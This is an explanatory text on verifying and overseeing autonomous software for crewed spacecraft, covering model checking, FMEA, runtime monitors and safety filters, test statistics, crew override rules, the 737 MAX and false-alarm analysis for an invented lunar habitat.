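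The group condensed about 3,000 lines of program into a 500-line model with only a few tasks. This took 12 person-weeks, and the verification took about one more week. Each search typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. The searches revealed five errors, four of them caused by tasks interrupting one another at unexpected moments. According to the programmers, testing would probably have missed them. Because the group had simplified the program informally, the model may have left out other errors, but every error in the model was also in the program.

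Remote Agent's own team relied on testing. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) explains that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds. They therefore ran hundreds of variations on cheap simulators, six unusual scenarios on a more realistic testbed, and mainly normal operations on the most realistic ones. They fixed more than 800 bugs in six months, but some of their assumptions were still wrong. For example, they tested the planner with spacecraft turns of up to 20 minutes, when real turns could take over an hour.

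Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. The team had arranged simulated failures, including a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and Remote Agent correctly made a new plan with the camera left on. It had met 70 percent of its objectives by about seven the next morning, when the team noticed the first sign of the deadlock described earlier. The deadlock had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. The team prepared a six-hour scenario overnight and ran it that Friday without correcting the program, and Remote Agent met the remaining objectives.

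Havelund and colleagues used the same weekend for an experiment. They obtained the executive's source code but not the location of the error. Some members read the code and identified about 700 suspicious lines, and the others modelled those lines without knowing what the readers suspected. By Sunday morning the model checker had reproduced the deadlock. Members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably, so the result depended as much on experienced readers as on the tool.

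The 1997 check could not have prevented the deadlock, because programmers wrote the faulty code afterwards. In addition, the group's purpose was to evaluate model checking, and it lacked the resources to verify the whole executive. The case is strong evidence that model checking can find errors that testing misses. It also shows that a proof covers only the code and properties that were checked.

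The main technical limit is the number of states in the model. Each additional on/off variable can double it, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion states. A counter with no upper bound makes the number infinite. The group avoided this by resetting its model's counter to zero after two.

Neural networks are even harder to verify. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, report a proof that one network would always dock a simulated spacecraft, moving in only two dimensions, at a safe speed from any starting point in a bounded region. They regard this as the state of the art, but also as a sign that current methods work only for small networks and tasks with simple physics.

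### One model for the FMEA and the behaviour

In most projects, safety engineers write the FMEA and software engineers check the behaviour, each with their own picture of the design. COMPASS, a set of tools that a European consortium built for the European Space Agency, uses one model for both. For the habitat's hatch drive, the work would go like this:

1. An engineer models normal behaviour. On command, the drive goes from "open" to "closing" to "closed".
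2. The engineer writes a separate error model, in which the drive can change from "healthy" to "seized".
3. The engineer specifies what each failure does. While the drive is seized, its position cannot change.
4. The software merges these into one extended model, which can behave normally or fail.
5. The engineer lists the unwanted conditions, such as "large leak and hatch open after 15 seconds".
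6. For each failure, a model checker determines whether it can lead to each unwanted condition. Every match becomes a row in an FMEA table.

The engineer can allow two or more failures at once, which a manual FMEA seldom does. The same extended model can produce fault trees. The engineer can also use it to check whether the FDIR logic detects every listed failure and whether the safety properties still hold after a failure. When the design changes, the engineer updates the model and regenerates the table.

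This automates the effects column, where people often make mistakes, but not the list of failure modes. The software would never add "detector misses a fast leak" on its own. It also finds only effects that the model includes, so it would miss the earlier case of a controller burning out its motor by pushing against a cable unless someone had modelled the motor's temperature. Because the FMEA and the verification use the same model, errors in it affect both, so engineers still need to compare the model with real hardware.

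### Contracts and Gateway's Vehicle System Manager

A single model becomes unmanageable when companies in several countries build parts of the same spacecraft. Assume-guarantee contracts divide the problem by specifying what each component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

In the habitat, the hatch drive's specification might guarantee that the hatch seals within five seconds, assuming that the drive has full power and nothing is in the way. The controller's specification might assume this and guarantee a sealed hatch within 15 seconds of declaring a leak. The motor's supplier and the programmers can verify their own parts separately. But if a cable lies across the opening, the drive's assumption is false and neither guarantee applies. The FMEA therefore needs a row for each assumption, covering the case where it is false.

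NASA planned to use such contracts on Gateway, its station for lunar orbit. The Vehicle System Manager was to run the station for long periods without a crew and with only intermittent contact with Earth, supervising a separate manager in each module. *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft* (Badger, 2023) justifies using contracts throughout this hierarchy on the grounds that the top level can work only if every level below it behaves correctly.

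The verification plan, which Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, set out, began well before the software was complete and continued after launch:

- **During early design,** engineers would derive contracts from the station's main tasks, divide them among the components and check them with a model checker.
- **During development,** they would run prototypes in simulation, then in an emulator called "Gateway in a Box", and finally on flight-like hardware. They would vary the inputs at random and inject faults.
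- **In flight,** a monitor would keep checking the software against its requirements.

The weak point was late integration. The team would have had only rough versions of the other modules until the end of development, so the finished modules could still have interacted in unexpected ways. The contracts would have reduced that risk if each supplier's module met its guarantees.

The team chose a tool called R2U2 for in-flight monitoring. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* explains that R2U2 received telemetry and checked the contracts against it, using temporal logic with time limits for the guarantees. The preliminary results were encouraging.

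Gateway never flew. NASA turned from an orbiting station to a base on the Moon, and in April 2026 it ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, the station's first living quarters. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that the module had widespread corrosion and that NASA's inspector general did not expect a working station before 2032. In August, NASA announced that it would use HALO's technology in three demonstration missions on the lunar surface, which will cover autonomy as well as power and communications. The Vehicle System Manager is still a detailed example of how to plan verification, but there is no flight record to show how well the plan would have worked.

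### Simulation with injected faults

A proof about the controller's logic cannot show that the hatch motor is strong enough or that the pressure falls as expected. Simulation can include the physics if it runs in a closed loop, where the software's decisions change what happens next. If engineers replayed a recording of a leak, the pressure would keep falling at the same rate after the hatch had closed, and they would not see that closing the hatch halves the time available to anyone in the leaking module.

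The FMEA lists the faults to inject, but not when to inject them. If the habitat has 20 important failure modes and six mission phases, engineers need 1,200 runs to try each failure at ten moments in each phase. Testing every pair of failures within the same phase, with ten moments for each failure, would take 114,000 runs.

Choosing the right moments to test helps more than adding runs. When Nayak and colleagues tested Remote Agent's planner, they identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and started new plans at, near and between those moments. The 88 resulting tests exposed two new bugs. For the habitat, similar moments would include when the countdown ends and when the hatch touches its seal.

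*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent account of how to move from simulation to flight. Its framework adds real equipment one stage at a time. The test case was a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

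The team ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the network on a flight processor and eight more with real attitude control hardware. The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. They also revealed an error in how the commands were calculated. Both problems would have been much harder to fix in orbit.

In flight, the satellite stayed far enough from the Sun, and its orientation was usually within five degrees of the simulated one. This agreement is slightly less impressive because the team ran these simulations after the flight, using the actual starting conditions. They say so clearly and recommend using ground tests to predict trends and limits rather than exact behaviour.

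The framework allows hardware tests with faulty sensors and actuators, but the team had not yet run any. The results are therefore good evidence that the network can perform its task with working equipment, though they provide little evidence about how it would handle the failures in an FMEA.

### Runtime monitors

A monitor checks the system during operation, when conditions may differ from any in the tests. The simplest kind compares each reading with a fixed limit. Dabney and colleagues find that such monitors often cause problems. At SpaceX's first operational crew launch, in November 2020, three sensors on the propellant heaters gave readings outside a limit that was too cautious, although the heaters were working.

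A monitor that also uses earlier readings can ignore brief noise and detect trends. A more advanced one projects the current trend forward and warns of a violation before it happens. In principle, a spacecraft could run a full model checker on board to search every possible future, but Dabney and colleagues consider this impractical because it would need too much computing power.

A monitor that runs inside the program it checks has access to the most data, but it may disturb that program. Reading from a hardware data link is safer. In the habitat, a monitor that took its pressure readings from the controller's memory would use the same frozen value as the controller, so it should have its own connection to the sensors.

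The satellite in the 2026 framework carried a learned monitor, or "watchdog", that used the neural network's internal activity to predict its performance. The watchdog's prediction started to fall about 900 seconds into the test, nearly six minutes before the network stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The network missed the requirement because it had correctly turned the satellite away from its target to avoid the Sun. Whenever the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target, no orientation satisfies both the pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. A simple calculation of the Sun's position could probably have given the same warning, so the test does not establish that the watchdog can detect a flaw in the network.

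Some monitors can also change a command, an approach called runtime assurance. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it in its three-year Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) programme, which used neural networks to steer satellites that inspect other satellites. Its engineers began with a hazard analysis and turned the results into constraints on the satellite's behaviour. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues say in one place that there are 14 constraints but list 11, including avoiding collisions, slowing down near another satellite, limiting fuel use and keeping sensitive instruments away from the Sun.

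For each constraint, engineers define a quantity h that is zero or more as long as the satellite is safe. If the satellite must stay at least 50 metres from its neighbour, then h = d − 50, where d is the distance in metres. A filter between the neural network and the thrusters enforces the rule

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

which means that h may shrink only slowly as it approaches zero. If α is 0.01 per second, the satellite may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 150 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 60 metres. A command that obeys the rule goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies all the constraints. A simpler design switches to a trusted backup controller.

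Most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds on the processors the team tried, including a radiation-tolerant one. This is comfortably within the 100 milliseconds per command available to a controller that issues ten commands a second. These times are the longest the team observed, not a guaranteed maximum. The team also tested the system in simulation and on drones that imitated satellites.

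Networks trained with the filter in place came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised them each time the filter intervened. A network that depends on the filter could perform well in every test with the filter in place and become dangerous if it failed. The FMEA should therefore list loss of the filter as a failure mode, and engineers should also test the network without it.

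The flight in 2026 also used safety filters, but the team has left the filter results for a later paper. Safety filters have a more basic limit in the habitat, because they need at least one safe command to choose from. If someone is stuck in the opening during a large leak, closing the hatch may crush them and leaving it open may kill everyone. The designers have to decide beforehand which constraint the filter should violate in such a case.

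### What a clean test record can prove

After a long run of successful tests, engineers can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N when N is large

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. With no failures in 300 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and a single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Eight runs without a failure, the number of hardware tests before the 2026 flight, would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 31 percent.

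Fast simulators can produce 30,000 runs, but realistic equipment usually cannot. Remote Agent's best testbed allowed ten tests in four weeks, and at that pace 30,000 runs would take about 230 years.

Runs with injected faults need to be analysed separately, because engineers inject failures far more often than they occur. If the habitat's controller responds correctly in all 3,000 runs with a seized hatch drive, the chance of a wrong response when the drive has seized is at most about one in 1,000. The FMECA gave a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³ that the drive fails to close the hatch during a six-month stay, so the chance that the drive fails this way and the controller responds wrongly is at most about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

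The bound also assumes that the test runs represent real operation. Remote Agent's deadlock depended on exact timing, which differed between the testbeds and the spacecraft, so thousands of opportunities without a deadlock on the ground were weak evidence of the rate in flight. Even if the timing had matched, 3,000 such opportunities would not have ruled out a deadlock rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, software that met the same situation hundreds of times a day could deadlock within days.

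The bound does not cover failure modes that nobody has listed, because a simulator includes only the failures and situations that someone has programmed into it. Suppose the habitat's engineers simulate 30,000 leaks without a wrong response, but no run includes a crew using the valve to equalise the pressure between the modules. If crews do this during one in 100 real leaks, and the controller always mistakes it for a new leak, the true failure rate is at least 1 percent, which is 100 times the calculated bound. Another million runs of the same simulator would lower the bound without changing the true rate.

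## Using the results to design how crew and AI work together

The habitat's simulator missed the equalising valve because nobody had programmed into it what a crew might do. The hazard report has a similar weak point, since it relies on people to wake up, make sense of an alarm and shut a hatch. A crew action may count as a hazard control only if the crew can complete it before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to effect

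### Crew actions as hazard controls

HEOMD-003 (Bayt), NASA's human-rating document for deep space, has no single rule for matching the response to the time available, but several of its provisions take that time into account. Warnings must reach the crew, wherever they are in the vehicle, soon enough for them to respond to the particular fault. If a hazard leaves too little time to detect it and react, the designers must rely more on the robustness of the design and may have to control the hazard differently. A plan to repair something in flight must leave a margin before the fault takes effect and allow for spare parts, tools, procedures and training.

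The rule exposes a gap in the invented habitat's hazard report. If the learned detector misses a leak through a 50 mm hole, the pressure switch wakes the crew, but they need 150 seconds to shut the hatch and have only about 98. Their action therefore cannot count as a control for that leak.

One remedy is a second switch that closes the hatch at 85 kPa, whatever the detector reports. The pressure would reach that level about 36 seconds after the alarm. If the countdown and closure take 15 seconds, the intact module would keep about 81 kPa. Filling the airlock or losing a heater would not trip this switch. The margin is thinner when the crew equalise the pressure after a leak, because both modules could then settle at 88 kPa, only 3 kPa above the switch's threshold.

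Of the four times in the rule, the first and last are the easiest to establish. The FMEA's detection column gives the symptom that sets off the alarm, and engineers can time the action with a stopwatch. Understanding and deciding depend on what else is going on. Someone who wakes to one clear alarm may understand it in ten seconds, but need two minutes if three alarms are sounding. Designers can save some of this time by giving every alarm the same first step, such as "gather at the hatch", so that the crew start moving before they know what is wrong. (The procedure would need an exception for a fire at the hatch.)

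The habitat's fault tree assumed that the crew fail to shut the hatch in time in one leak out of ten, and this assumption also needs evidence. To support even that modest figure with 95 percent confidence, engineers need 29 independent drills without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The volunteers should be asleep and not expecting an alarm. Repeating the drill with the same four people would provide much weaker evidence about the next crew than about those four.

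### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear example of a hazard assessment that relied on an untested assumption about people. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a falsely high reading. Software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly moving the stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down.

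The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's FHA of uncommanded MCAS operation in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had ranked the hazard as major in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, counter it at once with the normal controls and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure that ends with switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

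Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers only made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, and did not simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots felt the forces on the control column and saw the trim wheel turn, without the other effects of a false reading. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.

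The NTSB compared the two accidents with the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, on which the crew had the same problem, eventually switched off the trim and landed safely. The pilots responded differently on all three flights, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Other decisions contributed to the crashes, including relying on a single sensor and leaving MCAS out of the manuals. But the simulator test could have shown that the assumptions about pilots were wrong if it had started from the failed sensor.

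Boeing tested a hazard from the FHA without simulating the failure from the FMEA that could cause it. The FHA described one deviation, but the sensor's failure had several effects at once. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how all the resulting alerts would affect pilots' recognition and response, and that the FAA develop better ways to validate assumptions about them. The habitat's drills should likewise start with a simulated hole and let every resulting alarm sound. A real leak might set off the detector's alarm, the pressure switch, a low-oxygen warning and the hatch countdown within a minute.

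The case also shows the limits of an override. Pilots could switch off the electric trim, but that helped only if they worked out in time that the trim was the problem.

### Human error analysis

Human error analysis works like FMEA but examines tasks instead of parts. Bayt requires one for every mission phase, including the crew's planned responses to system failures, and wants each design review to show how the results have influenced the design. HEOMD-003 defines human error as either doing something unintended or failing to perform a prescribed action within the limits of accuracy, sequence or time, and these serve as the failure modes.

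Human error is only partly comparable to hardware failure. A person has no constant failure rate, because the chance of an error depends on fatigue, training and the design of the controls. Unlike a failed mechanical part, a person can also notice and correct a mistake. Four astronauts who rely on the same display are not independent safeguards, because a misleading reading can cause all of them to make the same error.

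Under HEOMD-003, designers should first try to prevent an error, then make it less likely and give people a way to detect and correct it, and finally limit the harm it does. The table applies this order to three errors in the habitat.

| Error | Prevent it | Make it less likely or correctable | Limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the equalising valve when the other module has lost its air. | A mechanical lock holds the valve shut when the pressures differ too much. | A cover protects the handle, and a gauge beside it shows both pressures. | A spring closes the valve when the person lets go. |
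| The crew shut the hatch and leave a sleeping colleague behind. | Everyone sleeps in the same module. | A panel at the hatch shows which bunks are occupied. | Each module has a pressure shelter. |
| Someone mistakes the leak alarm for the fire alarm. | (No complete remedy) | A recorded voice names the emergency and repeats the instruction. | Both responses begin with the same step. |

The second row shows why the order matters. A team that started with the panel might never move everyone's bunks into one module. Moving them takes almost no resources and removes the error at night, whereas the panel adds sensors that can fail.

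The valve's lock needs a pressure-difference limit high enough to allow a rescue. Because the modules have equal volumes, opening the valve with module A at 96 kPa and module B at 46 kPa would bring both to 71 kPa, which is just acceptable. A lock that engages above a difference of 50 kPa would let the crew rescue someone who has plugged the hole, but keep the valve shut against a vacuum.

The first human error analysis is due at the system requirements review, but the first summary of usability tests is not due until the preliminary design review, two reviews later. Early entries in the analysis are therefore educated guesses about how people will behave. Analysts should label them as guesses, because readers can easily mistake them for findings after several reviews.

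### Rules for mistakes, warnings and overrides

HEOMD-003 requires a crewed system to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe. "Operator" includes anyone who commands the system during the mission, so a mistaken command from mission control counts. The human error analysis and the hazard analysis together determine whether the system must tolerate more than one inadvertent action.

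The system must also tolerate an inadvertent action after any single system failure. Suppose the habitat's designers replaced the mechanical lock with software that released the valve whenever module B's sensor showed enough pressure. If the sensor froze at 96 kPa and module B then lost its air, the software would allow the valve to open into a vacuum. Through an eight-centimetre valve, module A would fall from 96 to 70 kPa in about 20 seconds. The mechanical lock avoids this because it responds directly to the pressure difference. If the lock jammed open, the spring would still limit the loss. Module A would lose about 1.5 kPa if a knock opened the valve for one second.

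Warnings have to cover faults as well as failures. If the habitat's detector reports "no leak" while the pressure drifts down, the crew should know that the readings conflict, even though no part has demonstrably failed. The warning must also reach them wherever they are, including in the airlock and the shelters. A loudspeaker would work poorly in a module that had lost most of its air, because thin air carries sound badly.

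The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the system wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort, but they do not need a switch for every part. In Bayt's example, an engine's propellant valves move too quickly for a person to operate one by one, so a throttle that moves them together gives the crew useful control.

The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless the transition to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The habitat's hatch is a borderline case. If someone stopped it halfway during a large leak and then passed out, both modules would lose their air. A button on each side that pauses the hatch for ten seconds, after which it resumes closing, is safer. With the five-centimetre hole, each pause lowers the pressure by about 3 kPa. The designers have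 to limit the number of pauses, because a person trying to escape from the leaking module may want the hatch open while a person on the other side wants it closed.

Under HEOMD-003, a crew who can only choose among options offered by the automatic guidance do not have manual control of the spacecraft. The rule covers flight path and attitude, but extending it to language-model assistants would be sensible. An assistant that offers three responses to an alarm may omit the right one, so the crew need a way to reach the underlying controls and readings without the assistant.

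An override can be simple. When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, the crew must be able to send at least three kinds of command: stop, continue and move away. A short list is easy to remember under pressure, and engineers can test each command thoroughly.

### From table rows to authority and displays

The FHA and FMEA rows contain most of what designers need to divide the work between crew and software. The time to effect determines which of them can act, and the detection column gives the readings that belong on the display. An action needs confirmation if doing it by mistake would be dangerous and there is time to ask. The effect of stopping an action partway determines whether the crew can override it.

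| Case and source | Who acts | Display | Confirmation | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak (FHA) | The controller warns the crew, and they close the hatch. | Pressure, rate of fall and time left | The crew check that the opening is clear and hold down "close". | Releasing the button stops the hatch. |
| Large leak (FHA) | The controller closes the hatch. | Countdown and "leaking module unknown" | None, because waiting for an answer could use up the time. | The crew can pause the hatch for ten seconds. |
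| Detector misses a large leak (FMEA row LD-01) | One switch wakes the crew, and a second closes the hatch. | The detector's verdict beside the measured pressure | None | The crew can pause the hatch for ten seconds. |
| False leak while the crew equalise the pressure (STPA) | The crew decide. | Valve position and total air in both modules | The crew confirm that they opened the valve on purpose. | The crew can release the hatch once the pressures are equal. |
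| Assistant names the wrong valve (FMEA of the assistant) | The crew issue the command. | The exact command and its target | The crew approve each command that moves equipment. | The crew can disconnect the assistant without affecting the controller. |

Confirmation loses its value if people give it too often or cannot tell what they are approving. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a demonstration on the International Space Station in which one action by an astronaut started a procedure that powered up an experiment rack, issuing 59 commands and monitoring 236 items of data. Asking the astronaut to approve each command would have defeated the purpose of automating the procedure. But a single approval covers the whole sequence, so the human error analysis has to consider the combined effect of all 59 commands if someone starts the procedure by mistake.

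A display also needs to show which values are normal. Houston had told the Artemis II commander, Reid Wiseman, that the spacecraft would get no farther than 219,667 nautical miles (406,823 km) from Earth. According to Live Science's *'We're never going to come home'*, the displayed distance kept rising past that figure, and Wiseman briefly feared that the crew would never return. Showing the expected range of values beside the current distance might have prevented that fear.

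Autonomous software can also handle a problem without the crew or ground team noticing it. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) designed displays to show the ground teams of a hypothetical Neptune probe what the software had decided and why. They tried mock-ups with operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and judged the approach suitable. The habitat needs similar displays. If the hatch sticks and the controller closes it on the second attempt, the crew should still be told that the first attempt failed, because this may be an early sign of a failing gearbox.

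*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a systematic way to find problems in how people and autonomous systems work together. It models the human and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and examines every point where information passes between them. The analyst considers whether the machine's output could be inaccurate, biased, variable, unstable, overconfident or unreliable near the edge of its intended use, and whether the person might misuse, abuse or ignore it. The analyst then traces each problem back to its causes and forward to its effects.

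Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented AI that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, one controller may stop reading it (disuse), while another may accept it without understanding it (misuse). Larwood and colleagues do not test the method with controllers, so its predictions about how people behave are hypotheses.

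Applying the method to the habitat reveals a problem with the "time left" display. In the earlier example, the pressure is 95 kPa and falling by 0.1 kPa per second, so the display would show about 290 seconds. If noise makes the measured rate swing between 0.05 and 0.15 kPa per second, the display would jump between about 580 and 193 seconds, and a crew would soon learn to ignore it. Averaging the rate over several seconds and showing "about 5 minutes" would be less precise but more useful.

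### False alarms

Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, had a false leak warning. Crew member Victor Glover recalled that it came 15 minutes before the engine burn that would send them out of Earth orbit (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). That burn would commit the crew to a nine-day journey, according to Smithsonian magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2*.

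The astronauts and mission control found normal cabin pressures and temperatures and went ahead with the burn, according to Notebookcheck. In JOE.ie's *Artemis II crew received terrifying message*, flight director Judd Frieling calls the warning a "false indication" and says controllers quickly knew there was no leak. Astronaut Jeremy Hansen recalls that the crew had to consider whether they were losing air, which could have forced them to return to Earth.

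Dobrijevic reports Glover's view that receiving the warning five minutes later could have changed everything. The crew therefore has to check whether an alarm is false before making an irreversible decision. Near Earth, Houston could help within seconds. Near Mars, a signal would often take more than seven and a half minutes each way, so Houston's reply to a question asked 15 minutes before a burn would often arrive too late.

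On 14 January 2015, a false alarm on the International Space Station warned that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin from the cooling system. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian part of the station (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026, *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*). Controllers found none of the other signs they expected from a leak and traced the alarm to a data-handling unit. Restarting the unit cleared the fault, and air measurements detected no ammonia.

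Both responses were reasonable. The 2015 crew could withdraw first and investigate later, because withdrawing was reversible and ammonia can kill quickly. The Artemis II crew had normal pressure readings within minutes, and abandoning the burn would have meant losing the mission.

Even an accurate detector will mostly give false alarms if real leaks are rare. Suppose that a leak occurs on 0.1 percent of missions, that the detector catches 99 percent of leaks, and that it gives a false warning on 5 percent of missions without one. Out of 100,000 missions:

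| | Missions | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 100 | 99 |
| No leak | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,094 |

The chance that a warning is real is 99/5,094, or about 2 percent. Written as Bayes' rule, this is

P(leak | warning) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

Crews should not ignore such warnings. There are about 50 false warnings for each real one, so a response is worthwhile if the harm it does when there is no leak is less than about a fiftieth of the harm of ignoring a real one. Waking the crew easily meets that test. Closing the hatch after a countdown probably does too, if everyone is in one module. Cancelling a flight to the Moon is harder to justify on the warning alone.

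If a second measurement has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a reading of no leak lowers the chance of a real one to about one in 4,800, while a reading of a leak raises it to 28 percent. The crew would have to choose the second measurement carefully, because another pressure gauge would also show a drop when air went into the airlock. An airlock status light, or a measurement of the total air including the airlock, would be much better at distinguishing that drop from a leak.

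Designers can also reduce the number of false warnings. For half of the warnings to be real, the false-warning rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent of missions. Raising the detector's threshold might achieve that but would usually make it miss more leaks. It is often better to keep a sensitive detector for alerting the crew and require stronger evidence before the controller moves the hatch.

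### Trials of crews and AI

NASA tested some of these arrangements with crews and flight controllers in its Deep Space Habitat trials, which Frank describes. With the crews in a mock-up habitat, the teams worked through routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The trials simulated communication delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. The teams worked through each combination of scenario and delay both in a setup that reflected current practice on the space station and in one that added AI tools for planning and fault management, new displays and new rules for communicating with the ground.

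Mental workload generally rose with the delay for both crews and controllers. The second arrangement reduced it for both groups and made coordination easier. This is useful evidence that the package helps, but it does not separate the AI's contribution from that of the displays or the communication rules. Lower workload also does not guarantee better decisions, because a crew could reduce its workload by accepting every recommendation without checking it.

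In a later trial on the space station, astronauts used software on 22 occasions over seven months to manage a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops, which ground teams normally managed. The software monitored 22 data items from the analyser and could detect 70 faults. Together, the crew and the software managed the analyser successfully 88 percent of the time. That is encouraging for a water analyser, where the ground can correct problems later, but failing about one time in eight would be unacceptable for the hatch.

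Frank also describes a fault-diagnosis system for the Orion capsule that covered about 3,500 failure modes, roughly the kind of list an FMEA produces. Engineers ran it on data from Orion's first test flight, with simulated faults added. Flight controllers thought the system would help them understand failures faster, given enough training. Their opinion matters because they would use the system, but a measured improvement in speed or accuracy would be stronger evidence.

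Newer work has gone further in design than in testing with people. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, had a human and an AI look for gaps in a robot's model of its surroundings. Their process has three stages:

1. List the situations that could follow from each action.
2. Challenge the assumptions about what each action requires and achieves.
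3. Consider what the model leaves out, prompted by a chatbot's questions.

ChatGPT proposed additions to the models, and one researcher narrowed them down. The team then tested whether a planner using the improved models could reach its goals despite randomly chosen problems. The planner succeeded in 350 of 400 tasks, including 49 of 50 in a lunar habitat. In a separate test, one robot handled the hazards in all seven trials of a lunar habitat task, and another did so in three of five household trials. The second robot failed twice because the lighting affected its colour recognition and it missed the hazard.

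Seven successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 percent. The human in the process was also one of the authors, and the team leaves recruiting independent experts to future work. The results therefore show that the method can improve a robot's plans, but not that astronauts would find the same gaps or trust the robot the right amount. In one domain, the suggestions began to repeat after about six rounds, but as with an FHA, this does not prove that the list was complete.

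Lopez-Francos and colleagues focus on the limits of the AI's authority. In their design, an AI coordinator helps the crew investigate an alarm but cannot decide for itself that the problem is over. It can propose actions that gather information, such as asking the crew a question or sending a robot to inspect a pipe. Separate software checks each request against fixed limits. Actions that change the spacecraft need the crew's approval, except for protective responses that engineers have approved in advance. When nobody is aboard, the system may carry out only reversible, pre-approved actions.

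The design also distinguishes three results that a hurried crew might confuse: no measurement, a failed measurement, and a measurement that found nothing. Even the last does not prove a module is safe, because a robot may find no ammonia in one corner while there is some in another. The habitat could use the same distinction for its seal sensor, since "no leak detected" and "no reading" call for different responses.

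Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype with a small talking robot, a mobile robot and several AI models, and tested it on a version of the 2015 ammonia alarm using simulated spacecraft data and ammonia readings. In the run they describe, the whole sequence worked, from the first alarm to the approved restart of the faulty unit, which shows that the parts work together. They have not yet measured whether the system improves diagnosis or helps a crew, and they suggest using NASA's simulated Mars missions to study accuracy, workload, trust and decision quality.

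Crew approval is a weak safeguard if people trust the machine enough to approve whatever it suggests. Sheetz and colleagues cite *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), an experiment in which a robot guided people through a building that then filled with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had just seen it navigate badly. Astronauts have far more training than those volunteers, so the result may not carry over, but it is a good reason not to assume that a crew will catch a mistake that the machine presents with confidence.

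A trial for the habitat should therefore include wrong advice and false alarms as well as real leaks. The proportion of real alarms is hard to choose. Volunteers learn to trust the alarm too much if every one in a drill is real, but if only 2 percent are real, as in the example above, engineers would need about 1,500 alarms to observe 29 responses to a leak.

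## Keeping the analyses true as the system changes

An FHA or FMEA describes a system as it was on a particular date. The invented habitat's analyses could go out of date for several reasons:

- **The design changes.** Suppose the crew attach a third module. The rule that adds up the pressures in two modules would then mistake air flowing into the third for a leak.
- **The software changes.** Retraining the leak detector changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while every drawing and line of code stays the same.
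- **The mission enters a new phase.** If the habitat stands empty for six months, nobody tests the hatch drive each week. At the failure rate in the FMECA, the chance that the drive can no longer close the hatch when a crew return is about one in 380, so they should test it as soon as they arrive.
- **An anomaly reveals a new failure mode.** The hatch motor might twitch whenever someone uses a radio nearby. The FHA already covers a hatch that closes without a command, but the FMEA has no row for radio interference, which could affect other motors too.

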